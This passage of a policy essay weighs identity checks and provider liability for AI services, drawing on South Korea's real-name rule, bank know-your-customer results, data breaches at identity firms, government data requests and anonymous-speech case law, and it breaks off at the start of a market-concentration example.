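Some critics of user tracing would rather hold companies responsible. A company is easier to find than a misuser, has more money, and can change how its product works. With the invented figures above, a victim who sues the provider needs only the first two steps, as long as the mark or log identifies the company. That gives her a defendant in 30% of cases (0.6 × 0.5) instead of 8%. When the misuser is careful, the figure rises from 0.6% to 12%. A platform that spread the content is even easier to identify, because she only has to find the post.

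Even with a provider to sue, the victim would have to show that it did something wrong, and a voice generator's makers can't tell from a sample whether the speaker agreed to the cloning. British Columbia's case is stronger on this point, because OpenAI's staff had read the conversations. The province argues that the product was unsafe and the company negligent, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

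Provider liability could also lead to the identity checks that its supporters hope to avoid. If courts decide that AI companies must warn the police about dangerous users, the companies will want to know who those users are and will read more of what they type.

Platforms can act against content from any source, including open-weight models. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires them to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. In the robocall case, the phone company Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million for its part in carrying the calls. If a fake clip appears ten days before an election, fast removal probably matters more to the candidate than a trial a year later. However, a platform that is penalized for leaving fakes up but not for removing real recordings will remove some real ones. Removal also doesn't stop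 the faker from posting again elsewhere.

A law can also make the company's liability depend on whether the victim can find the user. England's Defamation Act 2013 does this for websites. An operator who didn't write a defamatory post has a defence, but can lose it if the victim can't identify the author, complains to the operator, and the operator doesn't respond as the regulations require. A similar rule for AI services would let each provider choose between identifying its users and risking liability for what they make, without requiring licences or universal identity checks.

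## What real-name rules and bank identity checks achieved

The calculation above used invented percentages, but real measurements exist for two older systems. Some countries have required people to verify their identity before posting online, and nearly all countries require banks to verify their customers' identities.

### South Korea's rule for large websites

South Korea has the best-documented real-name rules for online speech. In 2004 it changed its election law to require people to enter their resident registration number, a national ID number, before posting on election-related websites, according to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*.

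Pressure for a wider rule grew after internet users hounded several private individuals. In one case, described in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho, Kim and Acquisti, 2012), a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway. A passenger posted her picture, and within days strangers had published her identity and were asking about her relatives.

Parliament passed the wider rule in January 2007, and it took effect that July. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc*, the decision that ended the rule five years later, gives the fullest account of how it worked. Operators of large websites had to verify the identity of everyone who posted on their public boards. The rule first covered portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites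 with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for all sites, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. An operator that defied an order to comply risked a fine of up to 30 million won, about $30,000.

Most operators paid a credit-rating agency to match the user's name with a registration number, phone number or credit card. They had to keep the record until six months after the post came down. Readers still saw only a nickname on most sites, so the rule made people traceable without naming them in public. It therefore resembles an identity check on an AI account more closely than a rule requiring people to sign their posts would.

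The government hoped that people who knew the police could find them would write more carefully, and it wanted victims to be able to identify whoever had harmed them.

### Did abuse fall?

The earliest official figures supported the rule. In October 2007 the information ministry announced that abusive comments had fallen as a share of all comments and that people were not posting less, according to *인터넷실명제와 우회로의 선택*, a 2011 article by the Korean media researchers 한 and 김.

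A later measurement by the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, was much less favorable. Malicious messages made up 13.9% of those it examined in 2007, and a year later the share had fallen by "0.9 percent", according to The Mary Sue's *South Korean Real Name Policy Proved Ineffective*. If that means percentage points, the share fell by about a fifteenth; if it means 0.9% of the earlier figure, the share barely changed. The comparison is also crude, because the rule was already in force for the second half of 2007.

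Cho and colleagues collected posts from the politics board of a leading portal, where people wrote under nicknames, and from a newspaper's forum, which displayed real names regardless of the law. They searched for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions in posts from the 60 days before and after the law changed, and from the same weeks of 2006, when no law had changed.

| Share of posts containing | 2007, before the law | 2007, after the law | 2006, earlier weeks | 2006, later weeks |
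|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words, portal | 5.2% | 3.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Slanderous expressions, portal | 31.2% | 28% | 29.2% | 33.5% |
| Swear words, newspaper | 4.7% | 4.7% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Slanderous expressions, newspaper | 18.9% | 17.7% | 21.6% | 17.8% |

(For slanderous posts on the portal after the law, the paper prints 22.7%, but its own counts work out at about 28%.)

Swearing on the portal fell by more than a quarter, whereas it had risen in the same weeks a year earlier. It hardly changed on the newspaper's forum, where users were already posting under their own names. That is what one would expect if the rule worked by making people with nicknames feel traceable.

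This result calls for caution because the comparison is with another year, not with a similar site that the law did not cover. The mood on a politics board depends on the news, and South Korea elected a president that December. The list of slanderous expressions also included a vulgar nickname for the sitting President, so the fall may partly reflect less criticism of politicians as well as fewer insults between users.

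The law also changed less than it appears to. Most large Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up, and their existing members didn't have to do anything in July 2007. The change for those members was presumably the publicity, from which they learned that they were traceable and that the government cared. A similar law would be a bigger change in a country where most accounts are tied only to an e-mail address, and might have a bigger effect there.

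It's also unclear whose behaviour changed. Most of the overall improvement came from people who posted at least 16 times a month, whose posts with swear words fell from 323 to 150. But when Cho and colleagues followed individuals, they found that people who were already swearing carried on at about the same rate. Of the 199 portal users who had sworn in the month before the law, 32% swore again in the month after it. In 2006 the figure was 30% of 378 users.

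When the researchers split these users by how often they posted, the improvement appeared among those who had posted once, while the heaviest posters got worse. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which attributes the improvement to frequent posters. Turnover could explain the difference, if some abusive people left and calmer ones arrived. Of the portal's users from the month before the law, 31% posted again in the month after, compared with 37% in 2006. Poynter (2012) quotes the researchers as reporting "no significant impact regarding a particular user's behavioral shift".

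Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구*, studied another well-known portal and found a different mix of effects. Swearing and slander fell in replies but not in the posts that started discussions. The fall was concentrated in replies to abusive posts, and unprovoked abuse in replies didn't decline. The numbers of posts, replies and participants all fell, and people deleted more of what they had written. According to Cho and colleagues, though, the study covered only ten days before and ten days after the law took effect.

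My best reading of these numbers would be a modest fall in casual abuse, which wore off or never reached most sites.

That reading is an inference, because the regulator and the academics studied different sites over different periods. The rule's second aim was to help victims identify abusers who would otherwise have stayed hidden, and none of these studies counted how many victims did so. This is the benefit that matters most to someone who finds fake sexual images of herself online.

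### Ways round the rule

Some websites avoided the rule by moving their comments to social networks. The technology news site Bloter.net came under the rule in April 2010 and closed its comment board in protest. Three months later it reopened comments through social networks, which the regulator treated as private communication and did not apply the rule to. By March 2011 about 110 news organisations, public bodies and politicians had copied the idea, according to 한 and 김, who think this is why the number of sites covered fell from 167 to 146 that year.

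The regulator decided not to apply the rule to such comments, saying it wanted to encourage new services. 한 and 김 think it had little choice, since enforcement would have meant persuading Facebook and Twitter to verify only Koreans. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012), both companies were exempt, while the Korean portals Naver and Daum and the social network Cyworld had to comply. Google refused to verify anyone on YouTube and instead switched off uploads and comments for users whose country setting was Korea.

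Fewer people left for foreign sites than the controversy suggested. Koreans called the move "cyber exile", and it attracted mainly government critics and the keenest debaters. Ordinary users would have had to give up a familiar site in their own language, their online neighbours and the reputation they had built there. But the people who did leave, or thought about it, tended to be the ones who wrote the most. In the summer of 2010, 한 and 김 surveyed 683 people who followed politics online and found that the more active ones were more opposed to the real-name rule. Respondents' views of how the rule had changed Korean sites were linked to plans to censor themselves or go elsewhere, though many people who say they will leave a website don't.

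### Why the court struck it down

In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously held that the rule was unconstitutional. It accepted the government's arguments that the aim was legitimate, that verification could plausibly help, and that the rule was not censorship, because nobody inspected the content of a post before it appeared.

The rule failed on proportionality. The judges thought the government could reach the same aim with less intrusive means, and that the benefits didn't outweigh the harm to free expression, the press and control over personal data. Their main reasons were:

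- Police can often trace a poster through an IP address. Someone who hides behind another person's computer could just as easily use another person's name and registration number.
- Victims can ask a site to remove or block a post, and can sue or press charges afterwards.
- The wording covered people who only read a board, although the regulator didn't enforce it against them.
- A site had to keep identity records for as long as a post stayed up, which could mean for ever.
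- Foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no registration number could not post at all.
- Users were moving to foreign sites, which put Korean ones at a disadvantage.
- The regulator's own research didn't show a significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts.

By then the regulator was already reviewing the rule (The Korea Times, 2011), after attackers stole identity data that companies had stored on millions of Koreans. Officials had assumed that the rule would reduce abuse, but years of surveys never proved that it did. This lack of evidence seems to have mattered a lot in the ruling that the rule was unconstitutional. *제한적 본인확인제 위헌 결정과 인터넷윤리 법제에서의 시사점* (황, 2013), a law professor's commentary, calls it one of the decisive reasons.

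The ruling covered only private websites. Public bodies still have to verify people who post on their message boards, and the court upheld that duty in 2022 by five votes to four (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*).

The election rule lasted longer too. The court upheld it in 2010, reasoning that false rumours spread too fast to correct during a short campaign. The same worry applies to a faked clip of a candidate released ten days before a vote. The court upheld the rule again in 2015 but struck it down in January 2021, in its *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*.

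Real-name rules are still popular in South Korea. In an October 2019 poll, taken after a celebrity's death that many people blamed on abusive comments, 69.5% of respondents favoured real names for online comments and 24% were against. In *인터넷 실명제* (손 and 정, 2019), Jeong Wan, a law professor, thinks it kinder to discourage abuse in advance than to let people write freely and then prosecute them. Son Ji-won, a lawyer at the digital rights group Open Net, replies that the big portals voluntarily kept checking identities at sign-up, and abuse continued.

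### When the audience sees the name

Some of the best-known research on real names addresses a different question, whether people behave better when their readers know who they are. In a much-cited 2016 study, Katja Rost, Lea Stahel and Bruno Frey analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German petition site where people could choose whether to show their names. Commenters who showed their names were more aggressive than those who didn't.

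Rost and her co-authors explain this by the purpose of the comments. People who attack a politician or company over a petition often believe they are defending a moral standard, so they see no reason to hide, and signing makes the attack more credible. But the commenters chose whether to use their names, so the result doesn't show that requiring names would make people who prefer anonymity more aggressive. It does undermine the idea that abuse comes mainly from people who are ashamed of it.

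Alfred Moore, Rolf Fredheim, Dominik Wyss and Simon Beste studied a better natural experiment, published in 2021. Their data covered 45 million comments on the American news site Huffington Post from January 2013 to May 2015, during which the site changed its rules for commenters twice. At first, anyone could open an account under any name and drop it at will. From December 2013, users had to authenticate their accounts through Facebook. In June 2014, the site moved its comments to Facebook altogether, so they appeared under the name on the user's profile.

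The researchers used the words in the comments to measure how complex the reasoning was. Complexity rose in the middle period and fell again once real names appeared. In the middle period, users had lasting identities that were hard to replace, but they did not have to show the audience their real names. Of the arrangements in the platform studies, this is the closest to what supporters of traceable AI accounts want. However, complexity is only a rough stand-in for the quality of a discussion and does not measure crime. A Facebook profile is also much weaker proof of identity than a passport.

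Studies of real-name verification in China have found mixed results. Li and Hui, in *The Impact of Anonymity*, analyzed more than 1.9 million posts from three large forums and found that the real-name rule of June 2017 reduced piracy only for a very short time, and that piracy increased in the long run. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two Chinese investment platforms that adopted verification at different times, and finds that information on the first to adopt it became significantly better relative to the other.

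Differences in motive may explain the two results. Someone who repeats a careless rumour about a share has little to gain from it, so a small risk of embarrassment or punishment may be enough to stop them. People who share pirated films have a stronger motive because they want the films. A real-name rule would then work best on people with weak motives, which resembles the Korean pattern, where quarrels became less heated but habitual swearers kept swearing. This is a hypothesis, since there are only a handful of studies and none of them covers AI services.

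Since 2022, China has also made platforms show each user's province or country beside their posts. This gives the audience information that the platform already had, so its effects would be weak evidence about identity checks whose results only a provider can see.

### How much criminal money the banks stop

Banks have run know-your-customer checks for decades, but the share of criminal money that authorities seize or freeze, the usual measure of success, is tiny. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated that governments in the European Union froze 2.2% of criminal profits from 2010 to 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%.

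Ronald Pol's 2020 article *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* estimated that anti-money laundering policy had an effect of less than 0.1% on criminal finances, and that compliance cost more than a hundred times the money recovered.

The decimal places in these figures make them look more precise than they are. Nobody knows how much money criminals make, so each denominator is a guess. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday complained in 2018 that governments had hardly tried to find out whether the system achieves its goals.

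Identity checks may also do more than help police seize money. If a drug gang has to pay a launderer 10% to get its money past the banks, the checks cost the gang far more than losing 0.2% to seizures. Bank records may also help convict someone whose money is long gone. Pol's fraction includes neither benefit, and both are hard to measure. The low seizure rates therefore show that banks rarely catch criminal money on its way through, but not that the checks are worthless.

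The monitoring part of the system looks wasteful. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, an American industry group, surveyed large banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up about 4% of the reports. The banks would like to file fewer, so the figures should be treated with caution, but they suggest that having AI companies report suspicious prompts could be similarly wasteful. Banks have a reason to over-report, because they can be fined for failing to report but usually not for reporting too much.

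Official evaluations have found a similar gap between rules and results. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012. But only about one country in ten effectively prevented criminals from hiding behind companies.

### Buying a company that nobody can trace

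Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested that weakness directly in an experiment they describe in *Global Shell Games* (2014). A shell company has no real business, and a criminal who opens a bank account in its name stays hidden unless someone has recorded the true owner. Under international standards, firms that set up such companies should identify their customers.

The researchers sent more than 7,400 e-mails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, posing as consultants who wanted a company. They varied the message at random. Some versions came from a low-risk country, and others hinted at corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money to avoid them.

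Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity document at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, even when the e-mail mentioned penalties. Offering to pay a premium made firms much less likely to ask for certified documents.

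The experiment measured replies to e-mails, and some firms might have asked for documents before completing the sale. Even so, it shows how a check can fail even when every bank does its job, because a bank can verify a genuine company without anyone knowing who owns it. AI developers that verify business customers by name and registration number would have the same problem. A customer could buy a company to hide behind, and the provider's records would still be accurate.

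Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the accounts of foreign customers at Danske Bank's small Estonian branch. The bank's own investigation later judged a large part of it suspicious. Many of those customers were shell companies that the bank had files on.

### Customers the banks turn away

Banks can face large penalties for serving money launderers. HSBC, for example, agreed in 2012 to pay American authorities $1.9 billion. Refusing an innocent customer loses a bank a little business and rarely leads to a penalty. Banks therefore have a financial reason to drop whole groups of customers who cost more to check than they bring in, which the industry calls de-risking.

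The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on the problem names three groups that suffer most: small money-transfer firms that migrants use to send money home, charities that work in dangerous places, and foreign banks with little business in the United States. It identifies profit as a primary factor in the banks' decisions. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported banking difficulties, and 42% said they had carried cash as a result, so the rule had pushed legitimate money out of the banking system, where it could be monitored.

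Identity checks also exclude people who lack identity documents. In a 2017 World Bank survey, one in five adults without a bank account gave missing documents as a reason. More of them cited poverty, and people could give several reasons, so missing documents alone don't account for the full one in five.

Korea had a small version of the same problem, because foreigners without a registration number could not post. An AI provider that faced heavy penalties for serving the wrong person, and none for refusing the right one, would have the same incentive as a bank to turn away doubtful customers. It might refuse whole countries, resellers, or people whose documents its software can't read. Losing access to a chatbot is less serious than being unable to receive wages, but the difference shrinks as more jobs and public services come to depend on AI.

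### How far the evidence carries over

The most important difference between banks and AI providers is that criminals usually still need a bank to spend the money they have made. A drug dealer who wants to buy a house with cash will usually have to take it to a bank at some point, and the seller has a bank too. Banks therefore have several chances to notice, and a court can freeze the money before it moves on.

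Someone faking a voice needs the generator only once. The clip can then spread without passing through an AI provider again, and closing the account doesn't remove the copies already made. The closest equivalent to the dealer's second bank is the social network or phone company that carries the clip. Cash is the closest equivalent to an open-weight model, but the comparison is poor because a clip made at home works just as well as one made on a verified service.

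Payments are easier to judge than words and pictures, yet most bank alerts produce no result. A satirist and a fraudster may type the same request for a politician's voice. Constitutions also protect speech in a way they don't protect bank transfers, which is why the Korean court required clear proof of a public benefit before it would accept verification.

The Korean real-name rule is closer in subject to AI-generated content than bank identity checks are, but it applied to people addressing an audience. Someone typing a prompt isn't yet speaking to anyone, so findings about how people behave in front of readers may not hold. Korean abusers also posted on the site that had verified them, so its operator could link a post to its author without a watermark. An investigator who finds a generated clip has to link it to the user who generated it, and may fail.

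The comparison with banks favours AI providers in one respect. Low seizure rates measure what banks catch in progress, whereas tracing starts after someone has reported the harm to the police. A provider's log can then show which account made the file, which is usually better evidence than a payment record.

However, the Korean judges' point about IP addresses also applies here. An AI provider that keeps logs already has the IP addresses, and often the payment details, for the account behind a clip. Evidence for verifying everyone would have to come from cases where those records fail to identify the user but a passport check would have done so. Neither the Korean studies nor the banking figures count such cases.

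## Costs to privacy and anonymous speech

Universal identity checks would apply mostly to people who never fake anything, and could harm them in four ways. Thieves can steal the identity files. Police and lawyers can demand a named person's records. Users may hold back from asking or saying things when they know their name is attached. People without an accepted document lose access.

### Stolen identity files

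On 26 July 2011, while South Korea's real-name rule was in force, hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. Together the two sites had 35 million users, according to The Korea Times, in a country of about 50 million people. IEEE Spectrum reported that the company estimated the hackers had taken some personal information from all of these users. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, e-mail addresses and, in encrypted form, passwords and resident registration numbers.

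Inside Privacy blamed the real-name law for making the breach worse. It is hard to say how much worse, because most large Korean sites were checking identities before the law required it. But unlike a stolen password, a leaked registration number could not be changed until 2017.

A smaller breach at the chat platform Discord in 2025 bears more directly on age checks. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says that attackers got into the systems of 5CA, a customer-service contractor, and may have seen the ID photos of about 70,000 users. 5CA had the photos because it reviewed appeals about users' ages. These users had been disputing a decision about their age, as people would have to do, with documents, when a chatbot predicts their age wrongly. In a later test with an outside vendor, Discord said that it could store submitted information for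 up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026).

The largest case so far became public in September 2026. IDScan.net, a company in Louisiana, scans driving licences for bars, car rental firms and cannabis shops. A criminal marketplace called Nexus offered 153 million of IDScan's scans for sale. IDScan told the Illinois attorney general that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). Both figures could be right if people were scanned about ten times each on average, but IDScan didn't explain its estimate, and Nexus advertised documents on more than 170 million people.

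The intruders who breached IDScan had access for about five months. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company then posted a notice on its website and blocked search engines from listing it.

Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, found in IDScan's documentation that the company kept every ID scan by default and that customers on its cheapest plan couldn't change that setting. Craig Allen Keefner, a trade analyst, reviewed 26 vendors of ID scanners and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep the images. At least 27 US states require age checks for adult websites, but Keefner thinks few of these laws effectively stop vendors from keeping the scans. In November, members of Congress asked IDScan and four other companies about storage, including Persona, which checks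 IDs for Anthropic.

Some of the stolen files included infrared and ultraviolet images that show the licences' hidden security features. Experts told Krebs that forgers could use these images as templates to fool automated checks. A leak at one identity company can therefore weaken the checks at others and let impostors pass them under victims' names.

A breach at an AI company could be worse, because one account might link a passport to years of private conversations. Anthropic reduces this risk by having Persona store the ID images separately from the chats.

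### Demands for a named person's records

A government can obtain a provider's records through legal process. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), American authorities need a search warrant for the content of chats, but only a subpoena or similar order for other account information. A judge must approve a warrant, while many US agencies and prosecutors can issue subpoenas themselves. The lower standard covers names, e-mail addresses and payment details, and would presumably also cover a verified legal name.

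Requests are growing fast. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2024, the OpenAI report for the same months of 2025, and the company's page *Trust & transparency* give these figures:

| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for chat content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
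| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose elevenfold in eighteen months but is still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed chat content from 84 accounts and other details from 307. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* lists 20 requests for account details and two for content in the same period. These counts leave out national security demands, which the law lets companies report only in broad ranges.

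Identity checks could change how demands for user data begin. At present, a name alone may not be enough for OpenAI to find an account. If every account had a verified name, police could trace a faked clip to its maker, but they could also start with a journalist or a protester and ask for everything that person had typed. Civil cases offer some protection, because OpenAI may object if a litigant hasn't first tried to get the data from the opponent.

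Courts have already had to rule on the privacy of chat logs. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. This requirement ended that September.

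The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and eventually accepted 20 million, from which OpenAI removed identifying details. OpenAI then offered to hand over only the conversations that a keyword search connected to the publishers' work. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 nevertheless required all of them. She thought that removing the identifying details and having a court order restrict who could use the logs protected users well enough.

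In its objection, OpenAI (2025) cited AOL's 2006 release of search queries from 650,000 users. AOL had published the queries without names, but two Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches. OpenAI also had its own reason to hand over less, since the logs could be evidence against it.

On 5 January 2026 a district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's decision. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but Stein thought wiretapped callers had a much stronger claim to privacy than ChatGPT users, who had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

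The case did not involve verified identities, and ID files stored separately from the chats would not have made the logs easier to connect to people. But it shows that a court can override a company's promise to delete data. A judge could likewise order Persona or Yoti to preserve ID images. The deletion rule in New York's chatbot law has an exception that might cover such an order.

### People who hold back

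The best-known evidence that surveillance discourages lawful reading comes from studies of Edward Snowden's leaks, which revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, fell by about 20% after the leaks. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries and found that, after the leaks, people searched less for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

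Both studies compare the months before and after a single event, so other news could explain part of the change. Bombers had attacked the Boston Marathon that April, and interest in terrorism was probably unusually high just before the leaks. A 2023 survey experiment in Kazakhstan avoided this problem. People who had just read a reminder of government surveillance were about three percentage points less likely to answer sensitive questions. An assurance of privacy had no effect.

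Research on chatbots is newer and mostly relies on what people report about themselves:

- In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive (*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025)).
- *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) looked at people who share a chatbot account. Some avoided certain topics or wrote more formally because the others might read their prompts.
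- In *LLMs for health* (2026), people who saw more risk in health chatbots were less willing to confide in them. Perceived benefits mattered more. An extra point on the benefit scale went with 0.45 points more willingness, and an extra point on the risk scale with 0.15 points less.
- In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost everybody had shared more when the chatbot seemed to understand them, and most had done nothing to protect their privacy.

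People worry about privacy but confide in chatbots anyway, perhaps partly because they don't know who can read their chats. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of June 2026, only 25% of respondents knew that the government can subpoena them. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but a low number is plausible here. A request for a passport would remind users of this risk much more forcefully than a privacy policy does.

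No study listed here measured how ID checks affect what people ask chatbots. The effect could be small, but it would be hard to confine to misusers, because a check that discourages someone who only mildly wants to insult a politician will also discourage someone who only mildly wants to ask about a lump or a drinking habit. On one Korean portal, ordinary posting fell along with abuse after the real-name rule took effect.

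### People without the right document

The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, most of them in Africa and South Asia. The problem is smaller in rich countries, but it exists there too. Before Britain began to require photo ID from voters, a 2021 survey for the government found that about 2% of the electorate had none of the documents on a long list, and that only 91% had one that was in date and still looked like them. If a service with 100 million users had the same proportions, 2 million would have none of these documents, and another 7 million might fail verification because theirs were out of date or no longer looked like them.

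The British list included travel passes for older people, which Anthropic doesn't accept, and Britain has no national identity card to show instead. OpenAI doesn't accept digital IDs, which rules out developers who carry their licence only on a phone.

Other people have a document but can't safely use it. A migrant with a valid foreign passport may want advice about an expired visa, one of the sensitive uses that OpenAI described to the court. A woman may be planning to leave a violent husband who keeps her passport. A check that works without government ID would help her but might not reassure the migrant.

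### What verification adds to existing records

Supporters of identity checks reply that most of this privacy has already gone, because providers hold users' IP addresses, device information and often payment details. The reply is right about many users. How much verification changes depends on where the search starts:

| Situation | What the provider already has | What a verified ID adds |
|---|---|---|
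| Police trace a clip to a paid account | Payment details, from which the bank can supply a name | One request fewer |
| Police trace a clip to a free account behind a VPN | An e-mail address and the VPN's address | A name, though perhaps that of a stranger whose ID someone stole |
| Someone starts with a person's name | Often too little to find the account | A direct route to the account |
| A thief copies the records | Chats, e-mail addresses, some payment details | Possibly a document and a face |

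The second row shows the main gain in accountability, which comes from the minority of users who have neither paid nor left a useful IP address. The last two rows show drawbacks that apply to everyone, including paying customers whom police could already have found. If someone's face data is stolen, they can't replace it as they would a bank card. The provider already has what users type, so verification does not reveal it.

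### Anonymous speech in American law

The leading American case is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Supreme Court sided with her and applied exacting scrutiny, which allows such a law only if it is narrowly tailored to serve an overriding state interest. The Court accepted Ohio's aim of preventing fraud and libel, but the law also banned truthful anonymous leaflets, and Ohio already had laws that punished election lies directly. A rule that identified every AI user to catch the few who fake a candidate's voice would face the same objection.

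Ohio made authors print their names for all to see, while a verified AI user's name would stay with the provider. Two later cases suggest that this difference helps but may not be enough. In 1999 the Court struck down Colorado's rule that people collecting petition signatures wear name badges. It contrasted the badges with a sworn statement that collectors filed afterwards, which did not expose them to angry strangers while they worked. But in *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002) it struck down a village's rule that people register for a permit before going door to door, partly because some would not want to give their names to the mayor's office.

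By contrast, the Court upheld an age-verification law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The Texas law requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority used intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It reasoned that states may keep such material from children, that this power includes requiring proof of age, and that the burden on adults was incidental. The dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, which is harder for a law to pass, because adults have a right to see the material.

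*Paxton* makes it harder to argue that every request for ID online violates the First Amendment. It doesn't settle the question for chatbots, most of whose output is lawful for children too. The majority's reasoning also depended on the ID being used to check age, whereas a law meant for tracing would need names, so courts would probably examine it more strictly.

American courts also protect anonymous speakers when someone tries to unmask them. Many follow a 2001 New Jersey decision, *Dendrite v. Doe*, and require a plaintiff to notify the speaker and show evidence of a real claim before a company has to disclose the name. Courts apply this protection case by case, and it allows a provider to know who its users are.

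### Europe's balance

European law is more willing to require that speakers be traceable. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had posted a sexual advertisement in a twelve-year-old boy's name, and Finnish law gave police no way to make the internet company identify the culprit. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life. His case resembles that of the woman who finds fake sexual images of herself.

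In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the same court upheld a German law that makes phone companies record who buys prepaid SIM cards. It considered the intrusion limited, partly because the stored data did not show whom people called or what they said. An AI provider that linked passports to chat histories, by contrast, would have a record of what identified users said. In 2021 the court ruled against Austria because Austrian courts had ordered a newspaper to identify commenters without weighing their freedom of expression.

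In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation also requires companies to collect no more personal data than their purpose requires and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. A company needs explicit consent or another specific exception to use facial templates made to identify people. A law could require providers to verify users, but it would have to be proportionate, and a government would struggle to justify keeping passport images where proof of age would be enough. The Korean court took a similar view of proportionality when it rejected the real-name rule.

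### Is a prompt speech?

McIntyre wrote her own leaflets and handed them to people. A government might argue that checking AI users' identities regulates a tool rather than speech, because someone who types a prompt has so far addressed only a machine.

American courts have treated the tools for making speech as connected to speech itself. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, and in 2011, in a case about violent video games, it gave creating speech the same protection as distributing it. The Court has also protected people who only receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the post office held back foreign communist literature until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck this down because people would be afraid to send the card. Having to upload a passport before asking a chatbot about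 communism could deter people in much the same way.

It is harder to determine whether a chatbot's answer is protected speech than whether a user's prompt is. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to hold that the output of a Character.AI chatbot was speech. That ruling concerned the company's defence. A user who writes a satirical script and has a voice generator read it aloud has a stronger claim to protection than the company did.

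Fraud and defamation are not protected speech, whether a person or a machine produces the words. A court could therefore let police trace a clip of a candidate once there was evidence of fraud, but reject a rule that identified every user in advance, because that rule would burden everyone rather than one suspect.

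## Entry barriers and market concentration

Identity checks and licences also cost providers money, and the same cost takes up a much larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. If the rules drive small providers out of the market or stop new ones from entering, the remaining firms gain customers without improving their services.

Economists define entry barriers differently. Joe Bain, who made the idea prominent in the 1950s, counted anything that lets established firms keep prices above their costs without attracting newcomers. George Stigler counted only costs that newcomers bear and established firms don't. If every provider pays the same yearly bill for identity checks, the bill can be a barrier in Bain's sense but not in Stigler's. A licence that newcomers must wait for while existing services keep operating is a barrier in both senses.

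### How to measure concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of every firm's squared market share in per cent:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_N^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred firms with 1% each scores 100. Because the shares are squared, a firm with 40% of the market adds 64 times as much to the index as a firm with 5%.

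Take an invented market with six AI providers, whose shares are 40, 25, 15, 10, 5 and 5%:

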